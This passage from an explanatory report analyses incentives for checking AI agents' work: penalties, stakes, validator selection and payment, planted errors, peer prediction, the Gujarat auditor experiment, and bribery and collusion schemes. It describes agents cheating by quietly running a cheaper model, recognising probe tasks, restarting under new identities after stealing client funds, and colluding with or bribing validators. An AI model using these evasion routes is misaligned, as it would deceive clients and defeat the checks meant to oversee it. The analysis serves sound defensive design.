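A user sends a question to a randomly chosen server, which returns an answer and a signed hash of it. With a fixed probability p, the protocol then picks a second server at random, and the user sends it the same question. If the two hashes match, the protocol pays both servers. If they differ, all the computers in the network vote on which server was dishonest, and two-thirds of them must agree to reach a verdict. The dishonest server pays a penalty. The first server can't tell which questions will be checked, because it answers before anyone knows whether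 there will be a check.

Zhang and Wang claim that honesty by everybody is the protocol's only Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and "pure" means that nobody chooses at random between honesty and cheating. The condition is

p > C/[(1 − r)(R + D)]

where C is the cost of computing an answer, R the reward, D the penalty and r the share of the network that a cheating server controls. In their example, R is 1.2C, D is 150C and r is 10%. The network then has to check only 0.735% of answers, or about one in 136. They contrast this with designs that let validators decide when to check, for which they calculate that 0.98% of answers would be undetected frauds.

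When r is zero, this is the basic inequality in another form. A server that cheats saves the computing cost, C. If a check catches the server, it pays D and misses the profit of R − C that it would have earned from honest work.

The checking rate in the example can be very low because the server gains only what it saves on computing by cheating. An auditor might instead take a bribe to overlook a flaw. If the bribe is worth ten times the cost of computing, the same derivation gives a minimum checking rate of about 7.6%, and at 50 times the rate rises to about 28%. A single rate for a whole network would have to be high enough to deter cheating on the jobs where it is most profitable.

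Zhang and Wang also assume that two servers never give the same false answer unless they are colluding, but their own example makes this doubtful. The protocol gives both servers the same random seed and has them use arithmetic that produces identical results on any machine, so that honest answers match. Two servers that independently run Llama2-13B instead of the larger model would therefore match too, and both would pass while saving on computing. If every server expected the others to do this, none would gain by running the larger model, so universal cheating would also be an equilibrium. Occasional test queries for which the larger model's answer is already known would expose the cheating.

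The protocol also shares the main limit of re-execution, since it works only for reproducible answers, and it needs honest voters to settle disputes.

Choosing validators at random matters just as much. If an agent's owner names a validator it controls, as ERC-8004 allows, r is effectively 1, so 1 − r is effectively zero and no checking rate is high enough.

### When an agent can abandon its identity

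A penalty works only if the agent can't avoid it. Suppose the auditor puts up one fixed deposit, accepts 100 orders at once, and does careless work on all of them before any check comes back. At p = 5%, it gains about 95g on the jobs that the validator doesn't check and loses the deposit only once. The penalty would have to exceed about 96g instead of 19g. If the auditor can then register under a new name, it also escapes most of the damage to its reputation.

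Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled this choice for agents whose reputation brings them business. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee, or it can betray its clients once, take some of the value they entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. The value it handles, v, grows with its rating and the length of its track record.

Let θ be the share of v that the agent could steal, φ its fee as a share of v, and K the cost of getting back into business afterwards. Without a stake, a betrayal brings more than honest work in the current period whenever

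(θ − φ)v > K

An agent that manages other people's money might charge a 5% fee, be able to steal half of what it holds, and have to spend $1,000 to start over after a theft. In the short run, stealing earns it more than honest work once it holds more than about $2,222. With $10,000, it could steal $5,000 and spend $1,000 to start over, which leaves it $3,500 ahead of an honest agent that earns a $500 fee. The real threshold is slightly lower because honest work also has costs, which this comparison leaves out.

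An agent that thinks ahead would also count the future business it loses. In the full model by Gatta and colleagues, betrayal pays if the immediate gain is larger than the difference between the future value of staying honest and that of starting again. Suppose the money manager expects to earn $10,000 over time from its current reputation. If it would expect only $2,000 under a new identity, betrayal costs it $8,000 in future income, which is more than the $3,500 it gains by stealing. If it could rebuild quickly and expect $8,000, it would lose only $2,000 and do better by stealing.

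Forcing a dishonest agent to start again with no reputation is still better than letting it keep its record. Gatta and colleagues show that, other things being equal, betrayal becomes more attractive the more reputation an agent keeps afterward. An agent with hundreds of good ratings and one theft may still have a respectable average rating. A registry therefore needs a way to link misconduct to the identity responsible. It also needs new identities to win business slowly, although this makes it harder for honest newcomers to get started.

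A good reputation gives an agent more future income to protect, but it also brings in more money that the agent could steal. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the second effect grows faster, so the temptation to steal increases as the agent's record improves. This doesn't mean that every well-rated agent will eventually steal, but a relying party can't treat a long, clean record as sufficient security for an unusually large job.

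Their remedy is a stake in proportion to the value the agent handles. If k is the stake as a share of v and each staked dollar costs the agent a in lost use of the money, the condition for betrayal to pay in the current period becomes

[θ − φ − k(1 − a)]v > K

If a is 2% and the money manager never holds more than $10,000, a stake of about 36% of the value it holds removes the short-run gain that this condition describes. A fixed deposit of $3,600 would do the same at $10,000, but it would be too small if the business grew to $50,000.

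Stakes also make honest work less profitable, because the agent can't use the money for anything else. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying a return on the stake, or taking the stake in tokens that are hard to sell and so have few other uses.

They assume that the system takes the stake after every betrayal. That is reasonable when an agent runs off with its clients' money, because the clients will notice. A careless audit may go unnoticed unless a validator checks it, so the stake has to be larger. For the $100 audit with a 5% chance of a check, the deposit came to about $500 per open order. If the validator relies on probes and the agent recognises 90% of them, the deposit rises to about $5,060. Locking up that much for a month at 5% annual interest would cost the agent about $21, more than a third of its $60 profit from honest work. The prospect of losing future customers could replace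 part of the deposit, but only if the agent would struggle to win them back under a new name.

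## How validators are chosen and paid, in theory and in a field experiment

The threat of a check deters an agent only if the validator actually does the checks. A validator may report a pass without opening the file to save costs, or stay silent about a flaw it found to get more work from the same customer. Both can happen without collusion with the agent. The strength of these incentives depends on who picks the validator and what it is paid for.

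### Who picks the validator and who pays

If the agent's owner picks the validator, as ERC-8004 provides, the owner will usually pay it too. Owners want passes, so lenient validators get more repeat business than strict ones, even if nobody discusses a verdict in advance. Fees may also fall below the cost of a real check, because a pass is worth the same to the owner whether or not the validator did any work.

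A client has more reason to want the truth. But an escrow like ERC-8183's refunds the fee after a rejection, so a client that has already read the $100 audit report gains $100 if the validator rejects it. A validator that depends on clients for work may therefore be too strict. Clients will also tend to buy too little checking, because each pays the full cost of a check that also helps every later relying party.

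In a stake-weighted lottery, neither the owner nor the client chooses the validators. A smart contract draws them at random, with odds in proportion to their deposits, and pays them from a common pool. Validators can't get more work by pleasing the owner or the client, or by checking carefully. One with 30% of the deposits gets about 30% of the jobs however well it does them. Unless it loses part of its deposit for poor checks, it earns most by spending as little as possible on each job. Weighting by stake does remove the advantage of false identities, because splitting a $1,000 deposit into ten of $100 doesn't change the total odds. In an equal-chance draw like that of Zhang and Wang, an operator with ten identities would have ten chances.

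Under open challenge, anyone may check a result, and whoever proves it wrong collects a reward, usually from the agent's deposit. Such a validator has no customer to please, but it earns nothing when the agent's work is correct, so it has little reason to check when errors are rare. It may also challenge without checking. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models rollups, which process transactions away from a blockchain and post the results there for others to challenge. In the model, validators with very little at stake would rather challenge at random and sometimes pay the penalty than bear the cost of checking.

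An authority can test validators' competence and accredit those who pass, but someone still has to choose a validator from the accredited list and pay them. If the audited party does both, it can look for the most lenient one. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their environmental auditors this way until a field experiment changed the rules for some of them.

### The verifier's dilemma

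If validators earn money only by catching bad jobs, they have less reason to check agents the more honest those agents are. This is called the verifier's dilemma. Suppose a check costs $0.10 and 1% of jobs are bad. A validator has to make 100 checks on average, at a total cost of $10, to find one bad job, so the bounty must exceed $10. If only one job in 1,000 were bad, the bounty would have to exceed $100. In either case, the bounty would have to double if the check missed half of the bad jobs.

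The share of bad work also responds to checking. *opML* (2024), which describes a way to run machine-learning models off a blockchain and settle disputes on it, treats this as a game between a validator and the party that submits results. Let C be the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a false result, and L the validator's loss if a false result goes unnoticed. Checking and idling are equally attractive to the validator when the other party cheats with probability

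C/(R + L)

If cheating is rarer than the break-even rate for checking, no profit-seeking validator checks, which makes cheating safe. If it is more common, validators always check, and cheating becomes unprofitable. The game therefore settles at the break-even rate, with one side cheating at random and the other checking at random. With a $0.10 check, a $10 bounty and no loss for the validator, that rate is 1%. A $100 bounty would lower it to 0.1%, but even a larger bounty would not bring it to zero.

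The result is much worse when checks are expensive. With a deposit of $500, the $100 auditor from the earlier example earns the same from careful and careless work if a validator checks one job in 20. If the validator has to redo the audit, at a cost of $40, and receives the whole deposit when it finds carelessness, it breaks even when 8% of audits are careless. The auditor would therefore be careless 8% of the time, the validator would check 5% of jobs, and about 7.6% of all audits would be careless and go unnoticed. A deposit of $5,000 would cut carelessness to 0.8%, but it would also cut checking to about 0.6% of jobs, because fewer checks are needed to deter an auditor with more to lose.

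### Adding more validators

A system could catch more false results by adding validators. *opML* points out that a single honest validator is enough to expose a false result. If each of ten validators is as likely to be malicious as honest, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. But this protection depends on honest validators checking the result, which they may not do if they expect someone else to.

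*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) models a party that posts a claim about the state of a rollup and validators who decide independently whether to check it. Validators who find that the claim is false share the claimant's deposit. If nobody checks a false claim, the claimant can steal everything in the rollup and the validators lose their stakes. In the paper's example, a check costs $1, the rollup holds $1 billion, the claimant's deposit is $1 million and each validator's stake is $100,000.

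| Validators | Chance that each one checks | Chance that anyone checks | Average checks per claim | False claims per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 99.9% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 99.9% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 99.9% | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Adding validators doesn't change the chance that at least one of them checks a claim. That chance settles at U/(R + U), where U is the amount a false claim could steal and R is the claimant's deposit, because at that level a claimant expects to break even on a false claim. With more validators, each expects to share the reward with others, so false claims have to be more common before checking is profitable. Moving from one validator to 12 makes an undetected false claim nearly six times as likely, while the validators together spend about five times as much on checking.

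Spare validators are still useful because machines go offline. If two of the 12 failed and the others checked no more often, the chance that nobody checks would rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If a lone validator failed, nobody would check.

Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to do better than the model because some validators are altruistic or care about their reputation. With the $100 audits, bad work would also rise only slightly, since validators would check so rarely that two would seldom check the same job. But the chance of a check would still be 5%, whether there were two validators or 200.

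### Planted errors

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, a protocol that lets Ethereum users pay others to run large computations. Teutsch and Reitwießner reject a flat fee for validators because it gives no assurance that they checked the work. They also reject relying on a bounty alone, because validators who expect no errors will not search for them. Truebit therefore ensures that there are always errors to find. About once in every 1,000 tasks, it requires the party doing the work to submit a wrong answer, and a validator that reports the error wins a jackpot.

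In the $0.10 example, planting errors to raise the share of bad jobs from 1% to 5% cuts the necessary bounty from $10 to $2. The average reward stays at about $0.10 per job, but validators receive it more regularly and still earn it when agents behave well. At Truebit's rate of planted errors, the jackpot would have to exceed $100 if natural errors almost never occurred.

The party doing the work must not be able to choose which tasks contain planted errors or warn others about them. It therefore commits to hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong. The hash of the next block, combined with a secret number the party committed to earlier, determines which answer it must submit. Validators see only the hash of that answer and must decide before the secret number is revealed whether to challenge it. If somebody challenges a planted error, the protocol reveals the right answer, so the client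 still gets what it paid for.

Jackpots create new ways to cheat. If the deposit were 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) and the expected jackpot 1,000, someone could submit a wrong answer, challenge it from another account and gain 990. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore require deposits larger than the expected jackpot. Validators also can't increase their prize by reporting the same planted error from several accounts. When k accounts report it, each receives J/2ᵏ⁻¹, where J is the full jackpot, so two accounts collect the same total as one, and three collect three-quarters as much. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019) describes a steeper rule for Truebit, under which the total payout halves with each additional validator, and discusses a linear payout as an alternative.

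Clients pay for the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. On a $0.10 task, the tax would be $0.50 to $5.

Planted errors test validators much as probe tasks test agents, and both fail if the party being tested can recognise them. Truebit's validators see only a hash, which doesn't show whether an error was planted, but a validator reading a code audit may be able to tell deliberate carelessness from the ordinary kind. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of their system.

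### Making validators prove that they know the answer

A protocol can also fine validators for idleness without planting any errors. In the "attention challenge" that *opML* adopts, each validator hashes its own address together with the result it has computed. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the validator must respond on the blockchain or pay a fine. A validator that hasn't computed the result doesn't know whether it has to respond.

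Let q be the chance that a validator has to respond, G the fine for a wrong response, and C the cost of checking. Checking pays if qG > C. If a model run costs $0.001 and the chance of having to respond is one in 1,000, the fine only has to exceed $1. *opML* puts the extra cost at about $0.002 per request, including the blockchain fee. If the check costs $0.10 and the chance stays the same, the fine has to exceed $100.

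Mamageishvili and Felten analyse a version that also pays validators for correct responses. If the reward and stake are large enough relative to the response rate, every validator checks every time. In theory, the protocol saves most by paying very large sums very rarely, though a real protocol can't pay out unlimited amounts at once.

Like re-execution, the challenge requires exactly reproducible results, so it doesn't suit the opinions of LLM judges. It also shows only that a validator has the result, which it may have got from someone else.

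### Payment for agreement

If a job has no exact answer, the system can compare validators' verdicts with each other. Zhang and Wang propose paying validators when their results match. This works when the result is too complicated to guess and stays hidden until everyone has reported. But a pass-or-fail verdict is easy to guess. If 99% of work is good, a validator that always answers "pass" agrees with a perfectly accurate one 99% of the time.

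An idle validator can even earn more than an honest one. Suppose honest validators independently give the wrong verdict on 2% of jobs. Two honest validators then agree 96.1% of the time, but a validator that always answers "pass" agrees with an honest one 97.0% of the time. An idle validator could also copy others' verdicts, as validators on the Bittensor network have done.

Peer prediction rules pay validators by comparing their reports with each other when the right answers aren't known, and aim to make honest work profitable. A rule by Shnayder and colleagues pays one unit when two validators agree on a job, minus the rate at which they would agree by chance, which it estimates from their verdicts on other jobs. Two validators that always answer "pass" earn 1 − 1 = 0. Two perfectly accurate validators also agree every time, but their verdicts split 99% to 1%, so their rate of chance agreement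 is 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%, and they earn 0.0198 units per job. This covers the $0.10 cost of the check if a unit is worth just over $5.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a general weakness in such rules. Validators can often see a feature of a job that is easier to judge than its quality, just as students grading each other's essays can see the length and spelling mistakes at a glance. Suppose every validator fails jobs with odd reference numbers and passes the rest. They always agree, and their rate of chance agreement is 50%, so each earns 0.5 units, about 25 times the reward for honest work, and spends nothing on checks.

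Gao and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the validators' verdicts can rule this out in every setting, unless its designer knows in advance how honest verdicts are distributed. The verdicts alone do not show which feature of the job the validators are judging. Validators that run the same language model may not need to settle on a shortcut, because they may all respond alike to a report's length or tone. In three of the experiments that Gao and colleagues cite, participants reported truthfully under peer prediction, but in another they settled on uninformative answers.

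In their alternative, a trusted evaluator examines each job with probability p, and the validator's pay then depends on how well its verdict matches the evaluator's. If the job isn't examined, the validator receives a flat fee. Honest work is profitable if pΔ > C, whatever other validators do. Here C is the cost of checking a job, and Δ is how much more an honest validator can expect to earn than an idle one when the evaluator examines the job. For example, if the penalty for passing a bad job is $200 and 1% of jobs are bad, Δ is $2. A check that costs $0.10 is then profitable if the evaluator examines just over 5% of jobs.

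Gao and colleagues show that every rule they knew of for combining trusted evaluations with peer prediction needs at least as many trusted evaluations as a system without peer prediction. If everyone else uses a shortcut, a validator that does the work loses its payment for agreeing with them, and the trusted evaluations have to make up for both that loss and the cost of the work.

This comparison holds peer prediction to a high standard, because it requires honesty to be the most rewarding outcome for everyone. Many peer-prediction rules make honesty a stable outcome without any trusted evaluations, provided that each validator expects the others to be honest. The proof also counts only trusted evaluations and leaves out the size of the payments, which suits grades or online points better than real money. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues that needs fewer trusted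 evaluations. Trusted evaluators check only the top layer of graders, whose reports then serve as the standard for the layer below. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top layer has strong enough incentives, but graders must know which layer they are in.

For a registry, the harder problem is finding a trusted evaluator. A university course has teaching assistants for this, but a registry would need human experts or jobs with known answers, and somebody would have to pay for them.

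### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat had been required to hire certified auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons each year. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common type in the sample. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

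The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly selected about half for a new system, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically ten days later. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

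Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 41%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the whole effect. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat measurements.

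Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely, made most of the reductions. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the measured effect. When Duflo and colleagues limited their influence, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

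The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors were offered a bonus for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no comparison group went without it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because auditors could take higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

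### From factory auditors to software validators

The old Gujarat system resembles a registry in which agents' owners pick and pay validators from an accredited list. Certification did not keep those auditors honest, so a relying party shouldn't expect accreditation alone to keep validators honest. It could also look for warning signs similar to those in Gujarat, such as fees below the cost of the computation or scores that cluster just above a pass mark. Since the same firms behaved differently under different rules, a validator's good record on randomly assigned jobs may not predict how it will behave when owners hire it directly.

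Software makes parts of the reform easier. A smart contract can draw validators at random and pay them from a pool. A second validator can also examine the same file, whereas a factory's emissions may change within ten days. But a second review of a code audit is often another opinion rather than an instrument reading, as a repeat measurement of pollution is. If both validators use the same language model, they may miss the same flaw.

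Gujarat also had few auditors, and they could not easily start again under new names. In the first year, 42 firms took part, and each four-person team could audit at most 15 factories a year. A software validator can take on far more jobs, and it can register under a new name after a scandal unless a stake or a verified identity prevents it.

The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity, which a registry cannot do. More accurate validation will improve agents' work only if clients stop hiring agents that fail validation or if escrow contracts withhold their fees. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken over time if the people who repeat the measurements begin to collude with the auditors.

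## The theory of collusion between validators and agents

Random assignment and central payment remove a validator's usual reasons to be lenient, but an agent may still bribe a validator if a false pass is worth enough to it. Neither reform helps if the agent's owner controls the validators eligible for assignment.

### Four ways to get a false result

An agent's owner can also run the validator. The owner then doesn't have to bribe anyone, and there is no accomplice who might reveal the fraud. A fine also costs the owner little if the money goes to another wallet the owner controls, for example as a reward for reporting the fraud. The main defence is the stake-weighted lottery described earlier, which prevents the owner from choosing the validator.

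An agent can also bribe a validator that has its own deposit and future business to protect. Neither side can go to court if the other breaks the deal, but a smart contract can hold the bribe and pay it automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents contracts for *trustless* bribery of the validators that run Ethereum.

Validators can agree on a false result without involving the agent. Passing everything unread saves them work, and failing good work can pay if they receive part of the deposit the agent loses. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for reproducible model output in which a committee re-runs disputed jobs. The output stands if at least two-thirds of the committee reproduce it. Otherwise, the operator that ran the model loses stake, and the challenger and the committee receive part of it. In a committee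 of nine, four dishonest votes would be enough to punish an honest operator, because upholding the output takes six votes and only five would remain.

Lastly, if a committee looks strict or returns a fail, the agent's owner can keep requesting new checks of the same work until one passes, and publicise only the pass.

### How often colluders win the draw

Suppose colluders hold 30% of the stake, a contract fills nine seats by independent draws weighted by stake, and six votes decide. The chance that colluders get exactly i seats is

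C(9, i) × 0.3ⁱ × 0.7⁹⁻ⁱ

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i seats out of nine. This comes to 2.10% for six seats, 0.39% for seven, 0.04% for eight and almost nothing for nine, or about 2.5% in total. If redraws are free, the chance of at least one friendly committee in n draws is 1 − 0.975ⁿ, which reaches one half after about 27 draws.

| Share of stake that colludes | Chance of six or more seats | Draws for an even chance |
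|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 226 |
| 30% | 2.5% | 27 |
| 40% | 9.9% | 7 |
| 50% | 25.4% | 3 |

A larger committee makes it much harder for colluders to win a vote. With 21 seats and 14 votes needed, colluders with 30% of the stake win about 0.06% of draws, so they would need more than 1,200 draws for an even chance of winning once. But a larger committee does much less to protect honest agents from conviction under a two-thirds rule like the one in *EigenAI*. Colluders with 30% of the stake get the four seats they need in 27% of nine-seat draws. With 99 seats, they would still get the 34 they need about 20% of the time, because 30% is so close to one-third.

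Charging for every draw makes repeated draws expensive. Colluders with 30% of the stake need about 40 draws on average to win a nine-seat committee. Those draws cost the owner about $36 if each member charges $0.10 for a check, and more than $14,000 if each has to redo a $40 audit. A registry could also allow only one draw per job, or show relying parties every draw, but ERC-8004 has no task identifier to show that two requests concern the same job.

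Under ERC-8004, an agent's owner can guarantee the result it wants by naming a validator that it controls. If a validator it doesn't control is slow to answer, the owner can send a new request to a different one, which Quicknode describes as the only remedy for an unanswered request.

The 2.5% figure assumes that each seat is an independent draw from a pool in which exactly 30% of the stake is corrupt. Concentrated stake breaks this assumption. Suppose each operator has a 30% chance of being corrupt, one operator holds 60% of the stake, and thousands of small ones share the rest. The expected share of corrupt stake is still 30%. If the large operator is corrupt, the share is 72%, and colluders win 77% of draws. If it is honest, the share is 12%, and they almost never win. Overall, they win about 23% of draws, nine times the 2.5% figure. Bribing the large operator alone would also be enough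 in 48% of draws, because it fills six or more seats by itself.

### What a bribe has to cover

Let D be the deposit a validator would lose for a false vote, and q the chance that somebody exposes it. A validator that cares only about money accepts a bribe B when

B > qD

A member who has deposited $1,000 and faces a 5% chance of exposure can expect to lose $50 on average by taking a bribe, so any bribe over $50 is profitable. Bribing six of the nine members would cost about $300, which is too much for a false pass on a $100 audit. But the agent may be working for a thief who wants the auditor to overlook a flaw in a program that will hold $50,000. To make six bribes cost more than the theft is worth, each member would need a deposit of more than $166,000, or more than $16,000 if exposure were ten times as likely. If three of the nine already belong to the thief's group, only three bribes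 are needed, and the required deposits double.

A validator that would lose future income if exposed needs a larger bribe to collude. *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026) proposes a blockchain whose validators earn a reputation that they cannot sell, and it adds the loss of the higher income that comes with that reputation to the fine. If F is the income a validator would lose after exposure, the condition becomes B > q(D + F). With F at $2,000, the bribe must exceed $150 instead of $50, unless the validator can win the business back under a new name.

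A validator might also refuse a bribe because a scandal would damage the whole network and lower everyone's income, but this is a weak restraint on small validators. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, studied bribes to miners, the operators who keep blockchains such as Bitcoin running. A small miner's choice barely changes whether an attack succeeds, and others bear most of the loss if it does. An attacker can therefore bribe many small miners for less than they expect to lose from the attack. A committee of many small validators could have the same weakness if their only reason to stay honest were the network's general health.

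### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Bribery can be far cheaper when validators earn their pay by agreeing with the majority. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a scheme devised by Andrew Miller. Suppose each committee member earns P = $1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The work is bad, so an honest member would vote "fail". A briber makes a binding promise to pay P + ε, say $1.10, to everyone who votes "pass", but only if the majority votes "fail". A member's income is then:

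| | It votes "fail" | It votes "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| The majority votes "fail" | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| The majority votes "pass" | $0 | $1.00 |

Each member earns more by voting "pass", whatever the others do. If all of them therefore vote "pass", the briber pays nothing, because it owes the bribe only to members who vote "pass" and lose. The briber doesn't have to convince anyone that the attack will succeed, since the bribe compensates them if it fails. In a committee of nine, at most four members can vote "pass" and lose, so the briber needs only $4.40 to back its promise.

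Buterin considers several remedies. One is to take a large deposit from members who vote with the minority, so that the briber's promise has to cover that loss as well. With $1,000 deposits, the briber needs about $4,000 instead of $4.40, but still keeps the money if the attack works. Another remedy lets the next round of voters decide who deserved payment in this one, but a briber who credibly corrupts some distant round gives voters in every earlier round a reason to vote as the briber wants. Members could also agree to split their votes just unevenly enough that the correct answer wins and some of them collect the bribe, but each would then earn more by switching to "pass".

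The attack assumes that nearly all members vote for whatever pays them most. If enough of them vote honestly on principle, the briber has to pay the bribes without changing the result. Buterin notes that Bitcoin-style mining has the same flaw in theory and has survived, possibly because of such altruism. A check that doesn't depend on the majority is a firmer defence. If a second layer of auditors has a 5% chance of discovering the truth and fining each member who voted "pass" $1,000, that vote costs $50 on average, so a bribe of an extra ten cents is no longer enough.

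### Late assignment and sealed votes

If the contract draws validators only after the agent delivers its work, and keeps their names secret until they vote, a briber has less time to find them. The agent also can't tailor its work to a known validator's habits. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the output of language models, applies the same idea to the validators' own evidence. Validators post a fingerprint of their intermediate results before a random draw picks the parts they must reveal, so a group that invented its results can't adjust them afterwards.

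Keeping the selection of validators secret doesn't stop a selected validator from identifying itself. A briber can post a standing offer in a public contract, which reaches whoever is selected without the briber knowing any names. If the pool is small, the briber can also make arrangements with every validator in advance.

Sealed votes work in two steps. Each member adds a long random number to its vote and publishes a hash of the two together. Once all the hashes are in, everyone reveals their vote and number, and the contract checks them against the hashes. The hash hides the vote until the reveal and prevents the member from changing it. Without the random number, anyone could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matches. A member that dislikes how the count is going could refuse to reveal its vote, so the contract has to fine members who don't reveal.

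Sealing votes prevents idle validators from copying diligent ones and a group from adjusting its last votes to the early ones. It does little against a group that agreed on "pass" beforehand. A member can also prove its sealed vote to a briber by privately sharing its random number, and once the votes are open the briber can see whom to pay, so the P + ε offer still works. Keeping individual votes secret permanently would make it hard for a briber to check how members voted, but the contract would then need another way to identify members who deserve a fine.

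### Audits, fines and informers

Alves and colleagues add a second layer, "light audits", in which a small random group of validators re-runs a published result. If 30% of the pool colludes and a light audit uses three validators, all three are colluders less than 3% of the time. However, a light audit cannot impose a fine. For that, somebody has to file a formal challenge, which a committee from the same pool decides. *VeriLLM* avoids relying on a committee by letting a single honest validator submit a cryptographic proof that the result is false. The contract checks the proof regardless of what the other validators reported, so colluders have to corrupt or block every validator assigned to the task.

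No such proof exists for an opinion. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, bases its minimum stakes on how likely each kind of check is to catch each kind of cheating. For output in the right format with a subtly wrong meaning, it estimates the chance of detection at about zero when validators only compare hashes, 33% to 67% when two of three redundant runs must agree under an LLM judge's criteria, and 70% to 90% for human review. By the basic penalty formula, deterring this cheating would take a penalty of less than half the gain from it if humans reviewed every job, and about twice the gain under the weakest of the judge-based checks, while no penalty would be large enough if the check detected nothing.

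Slashing also applies only to what the rules define as an offence. The bribes in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* pay Ethereum's validators for behaviour that isn't slashable, so the validators' deposits of 32 ether offer no protection.

Even a clear offence may go unpunished if the offenders control the punishment. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, examine validators who run a blockchain and could profit by approving two conflicting histories. The usual argument is that a validator would have to incriminate itself to find out whether others would join. Chung and Liu-Zhang show how to find out safely:

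1. Validators register their willingness in a smart contract. Registering breaks no rule under the standard definition of the offence.
2. At a deadline, the contract adds up their voting weight.
3. If it is too low to control the chain, they do nothing and lose nothing.
4. If it is high enough, they attack, and they keep the transactions that would slash them off the chain until they have withdrawn their deposits.

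Joining is then profitable for any gain above zero, however large the deposits. This idealised construction requires more voting power than an attack alone would, and it ignores any fall in the value of the validators' tokens. A committee that checks agents' work on Ethereum doesn't decide which transactions Ethereum includes, so it couldn't block a fine this way. It could block one if imposing the fine required its own vote or that of a committee from the same pool.

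Chung and Liu-Zhang also describe how a colluding group can counter rewards for informers, which are meant to break up such groups from the inside. Each member pays the group a deposit, which it loses if anyone in the group is slashed. A member can't profit by informing if the deposit is at least as large as the rewards it could collect.

Enforcement from outside is the last resort. In *EigenAI*, the owners of the stake can split off a new version of the ledger in which the guilty validators lose their money. Chung and Liu-Zhang likewise conclude that after a successful attack, the only effective remedy may come from an authority the attackers don't control, such as a court.

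### Contracts that turn colluders against each other

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang et al., 2017) describes the best-known scheme for rewarding informers. A client gives the same computation to two cloud providers and compares their answers. In a registry, the two could be an agent that runs a scanning tool and a validator that re-runs it. They could skip the work and agree on a false answer. The scheme uses contracts to change what each side earns.

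The *Prisoner's Contract* has two providers each put down a deposit, which a provider loses if it is caught cheating. Suppose the client pays each provider $10, honest computation costs $6, the deposit is $40, and a trusted referee charges $25 to recompute the answer. If the providers' answers match, both are paid and get their deposits back, so they make $4 each if they were honest and $10 each if they agreed on the same false answer. If the answers differ, the referee finds the cheat, and the honest provider gets its fee plus the $15 left from the cheat's deposit after the referee's charge, for a profit of $19. A provider that expects its partner to lie therefore earns more by telling the truth, so neither can trust the other's promise to lie. This works whenever the deposit exceeds the cost of the work plus the referee's fee, here $31.

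Providers can restore trust in each other with a secret smart contract, which Dong and colleagues call the *Colluder's Contract*. The leader, the provider that proposes the fraud, pays the other, the follower, a bribe of, say, $2. Each also deposits $60, which it forfeits to its partner if it alone fails to give the agreed false answer. A follower that betrays the leader now gains $19 but forfeits $60, a net loss of $41, whereas one that goes along makes $12. The leader makes $8, twice its honest profit, so both prefer to cheat.

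The client answers with the *Traitor's Contract*, which it offers to the first provider that reports the plot. The follower proceeds as follows:

1. It waits until the leader has signed the Colluder's Contract and paid in its money.
2. It reports the plot to the client and signs the Traitor's Contract, depositing $25 to cover the referee's fee if the report proves false.
3. It signs the Colluder's Contract, and then delivers the false answer under the Prisoner's Contract and the true one under the Traitor's Contract.
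4. The client calls in the referee, who finds that both providers gave a false answer. Both lose $40.
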